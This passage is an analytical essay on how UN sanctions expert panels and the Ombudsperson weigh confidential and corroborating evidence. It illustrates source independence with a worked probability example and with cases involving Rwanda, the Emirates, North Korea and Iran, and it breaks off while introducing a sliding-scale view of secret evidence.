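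The evidence for paragraph 22 looks strong because it combines first-hand accounts, images and admissions from inside the movement. But readers cannot tell how many recruits the experts interviewed, or whether the aid workers, researchers and intelligence sources had other evidence or had only spoken to the same recruits.

### When three reports are worth only one

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a second source that is independent of the first. Two sources are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. Two witnesses who watched a plane land from different hills are independent, but a witness and a journalist who interviewed him are not, because the journalist can repeat the witness's mistakes.

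Suppose a panel hears 1,000 rumours of arms flights, 100 of which are true. An informant at an airstrip confirms 80 percent of the true rumours and 20 percent of the false ones, so a confirmation is four times as likely if the flight took place. The informant will confirm 80 true rumours and 180 false ones, so only 31 percent of the 260 confirmed rumours are true.

Now suppose three informants watch the airstrip separately. All three will confirm about 51 of the 100 true rumours (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2) and about 7 of the 900 false ones (900 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 7.2). Of the rumours confirmed by all three, about 88 percent are true.

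If the second and third informants only repeat what the first one told them, all three will confirm the same 80 true rumours and the same 180 false ones. The panel then has three statements supporting each of these rumours, but the probability that any one of them is true is still 31 percent.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and each independent confirmation multiplies the first number by four.

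| What the panel has | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour alone | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report, or three that repeat one source | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports, with or without a third that copies one of them | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three independent reports and one equally reliable, independent denial | 16 to 9 | 64% |

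The last row shows why a panel should look for exculpatory information. Experts who stop after three confirmations will think the claim 88 percent likely, although a fourth witness could have reduced this to 64 percent.

The starting probability also matters. The Congo group uses patterns it has already documented to help verify circumstantial evidence. If an armed group has conscripted men in most of the villages it captured, a panel might reasonably start with a 50 percent probability that it did the same in the next village, and a single report would raise this to 80 percent. But if the earlier findings came from the same few contacts, their mistakes will also affect the starting probability. The Congo group relies on a long-standing network of sources and on intermediaries who have worked with it before. This helps it keep its knowledge when members change, but an intermediary who finds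 three witnesses may have chosen people who agree with him.

Intelligence reports from different governments are especially likely to repeat the same source without saying so. Only some states can photograph a remote airstrip from space or intercept a pilot's calls. They share the results with allies, whose analysts rewrite them as their own assessments. Suppose one government intercepts a call about rifles and passes a summary to two others, and all three tell the panel that the plane carried weapons. The originator principle may prevent the allies from admitting that they are repeating someone else's intercept, so the panel may not know that all three reports would be wrong if the first government misheard the call.

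The UN Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team reported, for example, that "Member States" had told it of 13 ISIL trainers arriving in the Lake Chad area from the Middle East. The plural could mean that several intelligence services detected the trainers, or that one did and told its partners. Readers cannot tell which, and the team may not know either. The states' disagreement over who led Lakurawa is reassuring in one respect, because states that give different names are probably not all repeating one report.

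A panel can sometimes detect copying without learning the original source. It can ask each government whether and when it collected the information itself, or look for a shared mistake in their reports, such as the same wrong registration number for an aircraft. If a government refuses to answer, the cautious course is to count its report as a copy.

Evidence of a different kind is usually better corroboration than another letter. The Congo group used photographs, satellite images and NASA's fire-detection system to support its account of AFC/M23 and Rwandan troops burning civilian buildings. A satellite sensor would not detect a fire that a witness had invented, but it cannot show who lit a real one, so the experts still needed witnesses for that.

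### Panel reports before the International Court of Justice

Congo sued Uganda at the ICJ in 1999 for invading it, and later relied on the findings of the panel on minerals. Uganda disputed the panel's methods in court too. In its 2005 judgment in *Congo v. Uganda*, the court said it would be cautious about material from a single source and about evidence prepared specially for the case. It preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge of them.

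The ICJ gave special attention to the Porter Commission, a judicial inquiry that Uganda had set up after the panel accused its officers of plunder. The commission's judges had questioned people directly involved, and both states accepted its report. The court read the panel's reports alongside the commission's. It held Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers and officers, including some of the most senior, but did not find that the Ugandan government had a policy of plundering Congo.

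Ricart calls this an endorsement of the panel's findings, but it was a qualified one, because the court could compare them with the commission's work. That work was also unusually good corroboration. The commission investigated the panel's allegations rather than choosing its subject independently, but it questioned witnesses itself. A mistake by the UN experts would not have led a Ugandan inquiry to conclusions that harmed Uganda.

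The court did not automatically accept UN reports elsewhere in the judgment. It declined to rely on passages about Uganda's support for rebels in which the Secretary-General acknowledged using second-hand accounts. It was less strict about killings and other abuses of civilians, finding without examining each incident that the "coincidence of reports from credible sources" was enough to convince it that massive violations had occurred.

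The court's approach is reasonable for violence on that scale, which many people saw in many places. It is riskier for a single event, such as one flight or one payment, where every report may come from the same informant. Several of the reports on the abuses came from UN bodies, whose staff may have spoken to the same victims. Before treating agreement between reports as proof, a judge should ask the writers of each report where they got their information. A panel that has promised its sources secrecy may be unable to answer.

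## How accused states contest panel findings

A state that a panel accuses has no court to appeal to. It can write to the sanctions committee, complain in the Security Council or lobby the governments that might punish it. A permanent member can also veto the panel's renewal. The objections usually take one of these forms:

- The sources are unreliable or unnamed. The United Arab Emirates argues that no substantiated evidence shows it armed a Sudanese militia.
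- The experts are biased. Rwanda accused the head of the Congo group of sympathizing with its enemies.
- The accused had no proper chance to answer. Rwanda complained that the same group had never raised its main allegation with Rwandan officials before a report leaked.
- The panel should not exist. Russia and China take this position on the panel for Iran.

### Rwanda and the M23 rebels in 2012

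In the spring of 2012, soldiers in eastern Congo mutinied and formed M23, an armed movement that later became part of AFC/M23. That June, in an addendum to its interim report, the Congo group of experts accused Rwanda of helping to create M23, supplying it with weapons and recruits, and sending troops across the border to reinforce it.

The group had interviewed more than 80 deserters, 31 of them Rwandans. It had also photographed weapons, obtained official documents and radio intercepts, and spoken to commanders and active rebels. At the time it required at least three independent sources for a finding and five to name an individual. Even so, much of its case relied on deserters whom readers could not identify.

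Rwanda objected first to the procedure. Its foreign minister, Louise Mushikiwabo, told the Security Council that the group's coordinator, Steve Hege, had sent a letter before a visit in May listing the topics he wanted to discuss. According to The EastAfrican's *Mushikiwabo leads delegation to defend Kigali at the Security Council*, she said that Rwandan involvement had not come up in the letter or in the experts' conversations. But the group wrote, in a passage quoted in Friends of the Congo's *UN Group of Experts Addendum*, that all six experts had gone to Kigali, the Rwandan capital, from 12 to 14 May, and that the government had not received them for substantive meetings on the issue. Congo Research Group's *Rwanda’s rebuttal to the UN Group of Experts* mostly supports the experts' account, citing diplomats in Kigali who said the visit was partly about the alleged Rwandan support.

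Both accounts can be true if the experts meant to raise the allegation in person and never got the right meeting. But a visit is a poor substitute for a written list of allegations with a deadline, and Rwanda could reasonably say it never received such a list. The experts also had reason to be cautious, because a detailed list might have helped Rwanda identify the deserters who had talked.

Rwanda also attacked Hege personally. *Rwanda responds to new DRC rebel support claims* (2012), a blog news item, reports that officials thought he was far too kind to the FDLR, a Congo-based armed group whose members included perpetrators of Rwanda's 1994 genocide. A coordinator with strong views could influence which witnesses the experts looked for. But to show that bias had damaged the report, Rwanda needed to identify findings that an impartial expert would have rejected.

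Rwanda's written rebuttal called the findings "unfounded" and "fabricated", according to The EastAfrican's *Congo crisis* (2012). That article put the rebuttal's length at 78 pages, while Congo Research Group counted 131. Donors were already suspending aid by the time the rebuttal appeared. The American announcement, reproduced in Friends of the Congo's *U.S. Statement on Withholding Aid From Rwanda* (2012), came in July, before the experts had published any answer to the rebuttal.

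The experts met Rwandan officials again after the addendum appeared and considered their written response. In its final report that November, the UN Group of Experts (2012) changed none of its substantive findings and went further, describing a chain of command over M23 with Rwanda's defence minister, James Kabarebe, at the top. The experts may have been right to keep their findings, but Rwanda's response came after donors had acted on the allegations and after the experts had defended their conclusions in public for months.

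States reacted unevenly. The United States withheld only 200,000 dollars in military funding. Britain delayed 16 million pounds of aid in July, released half of it in September, then withheld another 21 million in November. The sanctions committee listed M23 and several of its leaders but no Rwandan official. In October the General Assembly elected Rwanda to the Security Council for the next two years, which gave it a seat on the committee that received the group's reports.

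More than a decade later, in a mid-2024 report, the group estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo, and supported this with drone footage, photographs and videos as well as testimony. A Rwandan government spokesperson answered that Rwanda would continue to defend itself, which is closer to a justification than a denial. In February 2025, after the rebels had taken Goma, the Council unanimously called on Rwandan forces to leave Congo. The group again described Rwandan troops operating with AFC/M23 in its midterm report that December, and the Council renewed the group's mandate in 2026.

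The images probably made a flat denial harder to sustain. But the fall of Goma also made the war much harder for other governments to ignore, so better evidence does not fully explain the Council's firmer position.

### The Emirates and the war in Sudan

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. Journalists and Sudanese officials have accused the United Arab Emirates of flying weapons to the RSF through Amdjarass airport in eastern Chad. The UN panel on Sudan called these allegations "credible" in its January 2024 report, citing sources in Chad and Darfur who described deliveries several times a week.

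The United Arab Emirates denied sending any weapons. It told the panel that 122 flights had brought humanitarian aid to Amdjarass for Sudanese refugees. Flight records could not easily disprove this, because they show that a plane landed but not what it carried. The panel had called the allegations credible, which also left room for the denial, since a credible allegation may still be unproved. Most readers could not question the people in Chad and Darfur who had made the allegations.

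In April 2025 the *Guardian* reported on a confidential 14-page paper that the UN experts had completed in November 2024. They had tracked cargo planes flying from the Emirates to Chad, some of which appeared to be deliberately avoiding detection, and had mapped overland routes into Darfur. They had not established that the planes carried weapons.

The panel's public report that month contained no finding that the Emirates had armed the RSF. An Emirati official then cited it as showing that there was no substantiated evidence against the country. The report does not show this, because a panel may omit an allegation it is still investigating. The leak does not prove a violation either, since the experts who wrote it acknowledged the gap in their evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the experts left the flights out of the public report because the evidence was too weak or for some other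 reason.

More promising evidence came from mortar rounds found in an RSF supply convoy in Darfur. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the panel had asked Bulgaria about the markings on them. Bulgaria replied that it had exported the rounds to the Emirates in 2019 and had never received a request to allow their re-export. Anyone with the photographs and the export records can check the link to the Emirates without knowing the identity of a confidential source. The link doesn't show who moved the rounds from the Emirates to Darfur, or when.

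Sudan took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in March 2025, accusing the Emirates of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case two months later without testing the evidence. It lacked jurisdiction because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention without accepting the court's power to hear such claims.

The panel has also faced opposition within the Council, where Russia and China abstained from the February 2025 vote to renew its mandate. Russia's representative said the experts must be impartial and not use their mandate "as a battering ram", according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025).

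### What weapon debris can prove

On 2 January 2024 a missile struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. Three members of the UN panel on North Korea later travelled to Ukraine and examined the debris. They concluded that it came from a Hwasong-11, a North Korean ballistic missile, according to a report to the sanctions committee that Reuters saw in April. North Korea and Russia had denied trading weapons.

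The denials did not explain the debris. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, had inspected remains from the same attack and also concluded that North Korea had made the missile. Other experts could compare the engine, welds and bolt patterns with photographs of missiles that North Korea had displayed. The UN experts could not independently establish who had fired the missile. They relied on Ukraine for information about its path, and Ukraine said it had come from Russian territory.

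In an earlier dispute, the UN panel on Yemen went beyond such evidence. After Yemen's Houthi movement fired missiles into Saudi Arabia, the panel inspected remnants and found in January 2018 that they were of Iranian origin. It wrote that it had no evidence yet of who had supplied the missiles, but in the next paragraph it declared that Iran had not complied with the sanctions because it had failed to take the "necessary measures" to prevent the supply.

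Enrico Carisch, a former UN sanctions investigator, criticizes this step in PassBlue's *Playing Fair With Sanctions*. The Council had never defined "necessary measures", and he writes that in 20 years of sanctions nobody had used the clause to accuse a state of negligence. Britain put the accusation into a draft resolution, which Russia vetoed, and the Council adopted a Russian text that left the accusation out. Russia might well have protected Iran whatever the experts had written, but the accusation made Russia's objection much easier to defend. If the experts had said only that Iran had made the parts and that the route was unknown, Iran would have had to dispute the evidence from the debris.

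Carisch gives another example from a 2017 report on South Sudan. The panel described a Cairo company's possible attempt to sell armoured vehicles there, then cited two unspecified sources who said the supposed deal was part of an embezzlement scheme. It then called Egypt's role in the conflict a frequent source of regional tension. Egypt was angry, and Carisch thinks it had a right to be, because a doubtful story about a private company is weak evidence about the Egyptian government. He recommends that panels print the substance of every reply from the accused and describe the conditions under which they could give it.

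### The end of the North Korea panel

Russia was able to end the North Korea panel even though the panel had good evidence. On 28 March 2024, about a month before the experts reported on the Kharkiv missile, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the panel had come to serve Western interests, recycling biased information and analysing newspaper headlines and poor photographs. Russia also wanted the sanctions to have an end date.

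The panel had already been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons, so Russia had a strong interest in ending the panel's work. This does not prove Russia's motive, but the timing makes it hard to believe that Russia was mainly concerned about the quality of the research. If Russia had been worried about weak photographs, it could have asked for stricter standards. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April, after 14 years.

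In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Russia cannot veto the team, but the team asks its questions without a UN mandate, and the Security Council's sanctions committee has no duty to discuss its reports.

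The team relies mainly on information from its member governments, but also uses satellite images, shipping data and private research. In its first report, published in May 2025, it stated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. A second report that October covered North Korean cybercrime and used findings from security companies.

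This gives the team better access to intelligence than UN experts usually have, but weaker corroboration. Several of its members routinely share intelligence, so all eleven may be endorsing one government's estimate. The old panel's Chinese and Russian members slowed its work, but their presence gave some weight to any finding the whole panel accepted.

Governments outside the team have judged it largely by its membership. North Korea called it a political tool of the West and defended its cooperation with Russia as a sovereign right. Russia and China also reject the team. But the most dramatic allegation, that North Korean troops were fighting for Russia, was no longer in dispute when the team's first report came out. Russia and North Korea had confirmed it in April 2025, after months of evasion, because they wanted to celebrate the troops' role in retaking the Kursk region.

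### The revived panel for Iran

Russia and China oppose the panel on Iran because they say the sanctions it would monitor no longer exist. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Its *snapback* mechanism let a party complain of serious violations, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026).

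Russia argues that the three countries had lost the right to do this by violating the deal themselves, and that the United States had abandoned it in 2018. Russia and China hold that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired. At the vote on the panel in September 2026, the Russian delegation said the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The experts could not answer this objection by improving their methods.

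Russia and China can block some Security Council decisions but not others. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran in March 2026, because a vote to hold a meeting is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Eleven members voted for the meeting, and only Russia and China voted against it. But appointing a chair for the committee that oversees the Iran sanctions requires the agreement of all fifteen members, so either country can block it. The members also treat the list of committee chairs as a package, so a dispute over one chair delays the appointment of all the others.

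The negotiations for 2026 first stalled because the United States did not want Colombia to chair the committee on Haiti. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast July 2026* (2026) explains that Colombia gave way in December 2025, but by then the Iran committee had become the larger problem. Russia and China refused to accept any list that included it, while the Western permanent members insisted on including it.

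In the spring Colombia proposed a compromise. Members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would then publish a list of all the other chairs. The Western members accepted this, which was a concession because they had wanted all the chairs on one list. Russia and China were uncomfortable with it because the committee would still have to meet, which would imply that it existed.

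The deadlock has affected panels unrelated to Iran. The Council's monthly presidents have handled only urgent committee business. Between March and June they held informal meetings on seven sets of expert reports, including those on Libya and Congo. Committees could not receive briefings from their experts between reports, and many did not brief other UN members on the reports. Some Council members apparently wanted to minimize this work, because handling it normally would reduce the pressure for a deal.

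On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 said in a joint statement that the delay was the longest of its kind in the Council's history. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, as saying that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions. Nebenzya blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider sanctions that he said no longer reflected conditions in the countries concerned.

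In September, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported that the Iran committee had not met in the year since its revival. The committee's revived panel still had no members, because China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed in April. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) gives the vote as eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions. The mandate expired later that month. The chairs were still unassigned at the time of the veto, and no agreement had been announced by early October.

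Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every state even without a panel. The International Atomic Energy Agency continues to report on Iran's nuclear programme under its own legal authority, although Iran has restricted its inspections. The agency's job is to account for nuclear material, so it cannot replace experts who would trace shipments of drones or rifles.

On 1 October the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that the United States would push for an independent, multilateral panel on Iran while still seeking a UN one. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), he also said the United States had information that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. A panel modelled on the North Korea team could investigate that claim without Russia's permission, but much of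 its evidence would probably come from the United States, which made the accusation.

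## An independent official who reads the secret file

A person whom the Security Council suspects of supporting Al-Qaida or ISIL may have only a few lines about the allegation, whereas a government that a UN panel accuses can at least publish a rebuttal. Once the sanctions committee lists someone, every UN member must freeze that person's assets, bar them from travelling and keep weapons from them. The committee often acted on intelligence that the person could not see. Until 2006, anyone who wanted to come off the list had to find a government willing to ask, and a single committee member could block the request.

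### The Kadi judgments

The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He sued in the EU's courts because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. In September 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in his favour. It could review the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's decision, though not the decision itself. The judges found that the regulation violated Kadi's right to defend himself, his right to have a court examine his case, and his right to property. They gave the EU three months to correct this.

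The European Commission sent Kadi the committee's summary of its reasons, read his comments and kept him on the EU list. In September 2010 the EU's lower court annulled that decision too, because the summary gave too little detail for him to challenge it effectively.

The Court of Justice upheld this result in July 2013 and set out the conditions for keeping someone on the list. At least one of the stated reasons must be specific, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the listing by itself. If the authorities withhold evidence from the person for security reasons, the judges must read it themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. They may allow the person to see only a summary, but must then consider whether the evidence is worth less because he could not answer it. If the authorities also withhold the evidence from the judges, the judges decide without it. The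 EU had no evidence to support the committee's summary, so the Court accepted none of the reasons against Kadi.

By then Kadi was off the UN list. The Security Council had created the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment. At first the Ombudsperson could only collect information and set out the arguments, and one committee member could block a removal. In June 2011 the Council gave the Ombudsperson the power to make recommendations, and made it much harder for the committee to reject a recommendation to remove a name. Kadi's request reached the committee in November 2011, and it removed him on 5 October 2012. He did not receive the formal notice with reasons until 25 August 2014, according to the case list in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2016).

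### From petition to decision

A petitioner does not need a lawyer or a special form. The petitioner mainly has to answer the narrative summary, the committee's short public statement of why it listed the person. The petitioner can deny the facts, accept them but deny that they show any association with ISIL or Al-Qaida, or admit a past association and explain how it ended. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners* also invites people to include any "suspicions" they have about other reasons for the listing, so a petitioner may have to guess at the allegations in order to respond to them.

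In the case of Yassine Chekkouri, the Ombudsperson sent the petition to the committee on 23 June 2023 and then spent six months gathering information. In this phase the Ombudsperson writes to the committee's members and other governments involved, including the state that proposed the listing (the designating state) and the state where the petitioner lives, to ask for facts and, where possible, supporting documents. The Ombudsperson also searches public sources and talks to the experts who monitor the sanctions. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) notes that these experts had not supplied extensive information in any of the four cases then pending.

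During the dialogue phase, which normally lasts two months but can be longer, the Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and usually travels to interview them. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in February 2022, considered these meetings critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one case he could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he interviewed a relative and the lawyer instead.

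The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report that analyses the information, sets out the main arguments and recommends whether to keep the name on the list. Malanjum submitted the report on Chekkouri in April 2024 and presented it to the committee on 21 June. The committee removed Chekkouri from the list on 23 August, fourteen months after it received his petition.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays. In another case that summer, the committee heard the presentation and confirmed the listing on the same day. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. If they disagree, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide. The permanent members have a veto there, so one of them might be able to prevent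 a removal. In practice, though, the governments have let the Ombudsperson decide. By early 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

### How the Ombudsperson weighs secret material

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court's. A man who financed Al-Qaida in 2003 may come off the list if he has convincingly broken with it. A removal therefore does not prove the committee was wrong to list him, and the Ombudsperson makes no assumptions about what the committee knew at the time.

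Sometimes, though, the Ombudsperson finds too little information to show that the petitioner ever had a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL. Malanjum found this unsurprising, because the committee hears only the governments' side when it adds a name. He expected the designating state and other relevant states to respond to the petitioner's answer with more than the narrative summary, or at least to explain why the summary still justified the listing.

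Even when a national court had convicted someone, he looked at the information behind the judgment, compared it with the petitioner's explanation and drew his own inferences, because the court might have been deciding a different question by a different standard.

The Ombudsperson can rely on confidential material that the petitioner has not read. In two cases decided in the second half of 2015, Ombudsperson Catherine Marchi-Uhel was satisfied that the petitioners still knew the substance of the case they had to answer. Suppose a foreign intelligence service reports that a shopkeeper sent money to a recruiter. The shopkeeper can answer the allegation if he knows it concerns payments to that recruiter, even if he never learns how the service found out. If he knows only that someone accuses him of "supporting terrorism", he can do little more than deny it.

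### What states agree to share

The Ombudsperson cannot order a government to share classified information. The office has therefore signed agreements and made less formal arrangements with states on how they can share it and what the comprehensive report may say about it. Malanjum wanted states to settle these terms before a case began, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate.

A state that signs an arrangement does not commit to handing over every relevant file. The Security Council strongly encourages states to sign, and requires the Ombudsperson to respect any confidentiality restrictions a provider imposes. In the shopkeeper's case, the service might let the Ombudsperson read its report and tell the committee that confidential information supports the allegation, but forbid any mention of the bank. The other governments would then have to trust the Ombudsperson's reading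 of the report.

A provider has good reason to care about the wording of the comprehensive report, because all fifteen committee members receive it. Since June 2024, the designating state, the petitioner's home state and any other state that supplied substantive information have also received it immediately, even if they are not on the committee.

| | End of January 2016 | 26 September 2024 | 28 March 2025 |
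|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions since 2010 | 66 | 111 | 112 |
| Requests fully processed | 59 | 102 | 105 |
| Granted | 48 | 71 | 72 |
| Denied | 11 | 31 | 33 |
| Agreements and arrangements on classified information | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| States sharing case by case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States that never replied in recently finished cases | 0 in 2 cases | 7 in 2 cases | 1 in 3 cases |

The March 2025 figures come from the Russian edition of the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's half-yearly report, *Доклад Канцелярии Омбудсмена* (2025). The committee removed another name through the same process on 9 June 2025, according to Bahamas Customs' copy of a UN press release, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). At least 73 requests have therefore been granted.

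Petitioners succeeded in 81 percent of the cases finished by January 2016, but in only 24 of the next 46, or about 52 percent. The United States signed its arrangement in November 2015, after the office had finished most of the early cases. Better access to American intelligence may have helped states defend some later listings, but people with strong claims probably also applied first. Nobody outside the process can read the reports to find out which explanation matters more.

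The UN Office of the Ombudsperson lists 21 states, most of them Western, that have signed agreements or arrangements on access to confidential information. The list does not include Russia, China or any state in North Africa or the Arabian peninsula. Iraq signed in 2022, and Syria agreed in 2016 to share information case by case. A state can still help without signing, but the Ombudsperson then has to negotiate the conditions during the case.

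In the six months to September 2024, replies from designating states ranged from a bare statement of opinion to detailed information. Suppose one state writes only that the shopkeeper remains dangerous, while another sends a dated bank record. The Ombudsperson can ask the shopkeeper about the payment and check whether the account was his, but the first state has supplied nothing to check. If that state's opinion alone could keep the shopkeeper on the list, the review would add little to the committee's original decision. Malanjum wrote that he gave serious consideration to governments' opinions, but that they should not try to "influence or coax" him towards a result.

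### Can a reader replace disclosure?

An independent reader can examine material that a government would never give to a suspected terrorist or his lawyer. The Ombudsperson is not trying to win a prosecution, hears from both sides, and does more than the special counsel at the Lebanon tribunal, who advised a judge on what could replace a secret document. In the Lubanga case, the prosecutor at first asked the judges to trust his opinion of documents they had not seen. A committee member who distrusts the designating state can instead rely on someone who has questioned the petitioner and may have read the underlying file.

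The record suggests that this procedure is a real check on governments. By March 2025 the committee had granted about two thirds of the delisting requests that completed the process, although it had put those names on the list itself. Marchi-Uhel called it the most robust procedure attached to the Council's targeted sanctions.

A petitioner still cannot correct a mistake he never hears about, and even a careful reader of the file doesn't know his life as well as he does. Suppose the payment to the recruiter came from a cousin with the same name. The Ombudsperson might discover this by asking the shopkeeper about his relatives, but would need some reason to ask. If the file dates the alleged conduct to a day when the shopkeeper was in hospital, he could quickly disprove the allegation, provided the Ombudsperson is allowed to tell him the date.

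The petitioner now learns more, but only after his case has been decided. Until 2024 he received only a letter summarizing the reasons, which Marchi-Uhel considered a gap in the fairness of the process. He now receives the comprehensive report, with passages removed only for security. Chekkouri received his on 6 September 2024, two weeks after the committee had removed him from the list. A petitioner who stays on the list also gets the report, but he cannot appeal. He can submit a new petition if he has relevant additional information, and finding an error in the report may lead him to such information. But he has to go through the whole process again, and Malanjum returned one repeat petition in the six months to March 2025 because it contained nothing new.

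Lawyers cannot learn from other people's cases either, because the comprehensive reports are confidential. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted versions when the committee removes someone from the sanctions list. He acknowledged that states might share less if they expected publication. In March 2025 he was still waiting for the Council to appoint a new committee chair with whom he could discuss the idea.

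Governments also choose what the Ombudsperson sees. A state that wants to keep someone listed has a reason to share its supporting evidence, because withholding it makes removal more likely. Serbia had the opposite incentive at the International Court of Justice, where Bosnia had to prove its case and Serbia gained by keeping the defence council's minutes closed. But the burden of defending a listing gives a state no reason to share evidence against it. The state could share a report of the shopkeeper's payment and withhold an intercept in which the recruiter complains that the shopkeeper refused to pay. The Ombudsperson could ask other governments, but a service that obtained the intercept from an ally might need the ally's permission to share it.

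The office is also weaker than its influence on the committee suggests. The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson, who may not take instructions from any government. But in 2016 Marchi-Uhel was working under a consultancy contract, and she repeated the view of her predecessor, Kimberly Prost, that one of its clauses was fundamentally inconsistent with an independent role. When the office's only legal officer went on maternity leave, the UN Secretariat consulted Marchi-Uhel about replacement candidates but would not let her attend the formal interviews, even as an observer. Prost had to return after her term to present reports she had written, and the contract did not allow the UN to pay her adequately for this.

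Malanjum reported in 2024 that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his own staff but that the underlying problems remained. The UN also controlled his travel budget, and the next year a shortage of money prevented him from interviewing a petitioner on time, so the committee had to give him two more months. The official who checks the governments therefore depends for staff, pay and travel on the organisation those governments run, though none of this shows that anyone influenced a recommendation.

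Such an office also depends heavily on one person. Malanjum submitted his resignation in March 2025, effective 1 October, and told a new petitioner how it would affect the case. There is no deputy to protect the staff's independence when the post is empty. The Council must renew the office's mandate every few years, and last did so in June 2024, for 36 months.

In its 2013 Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice acknowledged that the UN procedure had improved since 2009 but found that it still did not give listed people effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson can recommend removal but cannot order it or compensate anyone for years without access to their money.

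The best remedy for unseen errors may be for the Ombudsperson to send the petitioner the redacted report before the committee discusses it. He could then point out the wrong cousin or the stay in hospital while the decision was still open. The governments already accept that he can read this version afterwards, so sending it a month earlier would reveal no more secrets. The change would delay the decision a little, and it would not help him spot mistakes in the passages that the providers had blacked out.

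## Whether a binding finding may rest on secret information

The Ombudsperson may rely on evidence that the petitioner never sees, but can only recommend a result. A *binding finding* itself creates legal duties or penalties. For example, if an inspection body finds that a state has built a banned weapon, a treaty might oblige other states to stop trading with that state. If the main evidence comes from an informant, the accused state will probably never see it.

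### The argument for a lead-only rule

The case against binding findings of this kind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those whom a finding binds must be able to challenge it.
2. To challenge it, they must know the evidence for it.
3. They cannot know evidence that the body has to keep secret.
4. A binding finding therefore may not rest on secret evidence. Investigators may still use such evidence to decide where to look, as prosecutors did under the ICTY's Rule 70(B).

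Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, followed an even stricter rule. On 14 February 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors must base their reports only on evidence they can "themselves, examine and present publicly", according to the UN text of his speech. He applied this rule to all his reports, although they did not themselves impose penalties.

Suppose an intelligence service tells inspectors that a fertiliser plant is secretly making nerve agent. Its only source is a chemist who works there.

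A state's right to challenge a finding should depend on what usually follows from the finding, even when the inspectors can only advise. The state loses no legal right when they report an allegation, but their advice can have much the same effect as an order, as it did when donors suspended aid to Rwanda.

Critics of the second premise point out that the state may not need to read the chemist's statement. An independent expert could question him in private, and the state could receive a summary alleging that it made nerve agent in Building 4 in March. If a flood had closed the building that month, the state could prove it without learning who had accused it. But the details that make the summary useful may also identify the chemist, and an expert working without the state's help may not know about the flood. A weaker version of the premise is still defensible. The state must know enough to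 disprove a false allegation, which may be less than all the evidence.

Secrecy may also be partial or temporary. The service could release the statement once the chemist has left the country, much as the providers in the Lubanga case released documents they had first withheld. The possibility of later release is a good reason for a body to delay its finding if it can, but it does not justify punishing the state now based on a document the state may see only later.

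Urgency is the hardest problem for the rule. If the chemist reports that trucks will collect the nerve agent tomorrow, inspectors may have no time to find other evidence. A defender of the rule could allow an emergency order that keeps the trucks at the plant for a week and lapses unless inspectors find evidence they can show. But this would still be an exception to the rule, because the order binds the plant on the word of a hidden witness. Governments could also abuse it, since the government that supplies the secret is often the one that says there is no time to check.

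### The sliding scale

The rival view is that the less of the evidence the accused can see, the milder the consequence should be. The International Criminal Court already works somewhat like this, because its rules on evidence are stricter for a conviction than for an arrest warrant.

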